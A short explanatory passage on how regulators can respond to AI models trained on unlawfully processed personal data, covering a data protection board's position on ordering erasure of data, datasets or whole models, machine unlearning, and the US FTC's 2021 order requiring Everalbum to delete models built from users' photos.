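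The Board says that if a developer trained a model on unlawfully processed data, authorities can order the developer to erase that data. Where this is not possible, they may order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model, if that is proportionate. The Board also mentions unlearning techniques as a possible response when people report that a model reproduces their data, but it does not prescribe a method or require the result to be equivalent to retraining the model without their data.

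Regulators elsewhere have also ordered companies to delete models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, the developer of a photo app, to delete models and algorithms it had developed using its users' photos and videos. To check compliance, a regulator has to establish that the company deleted every copy of the model, but doesn't have to measure how any photo influenced it.
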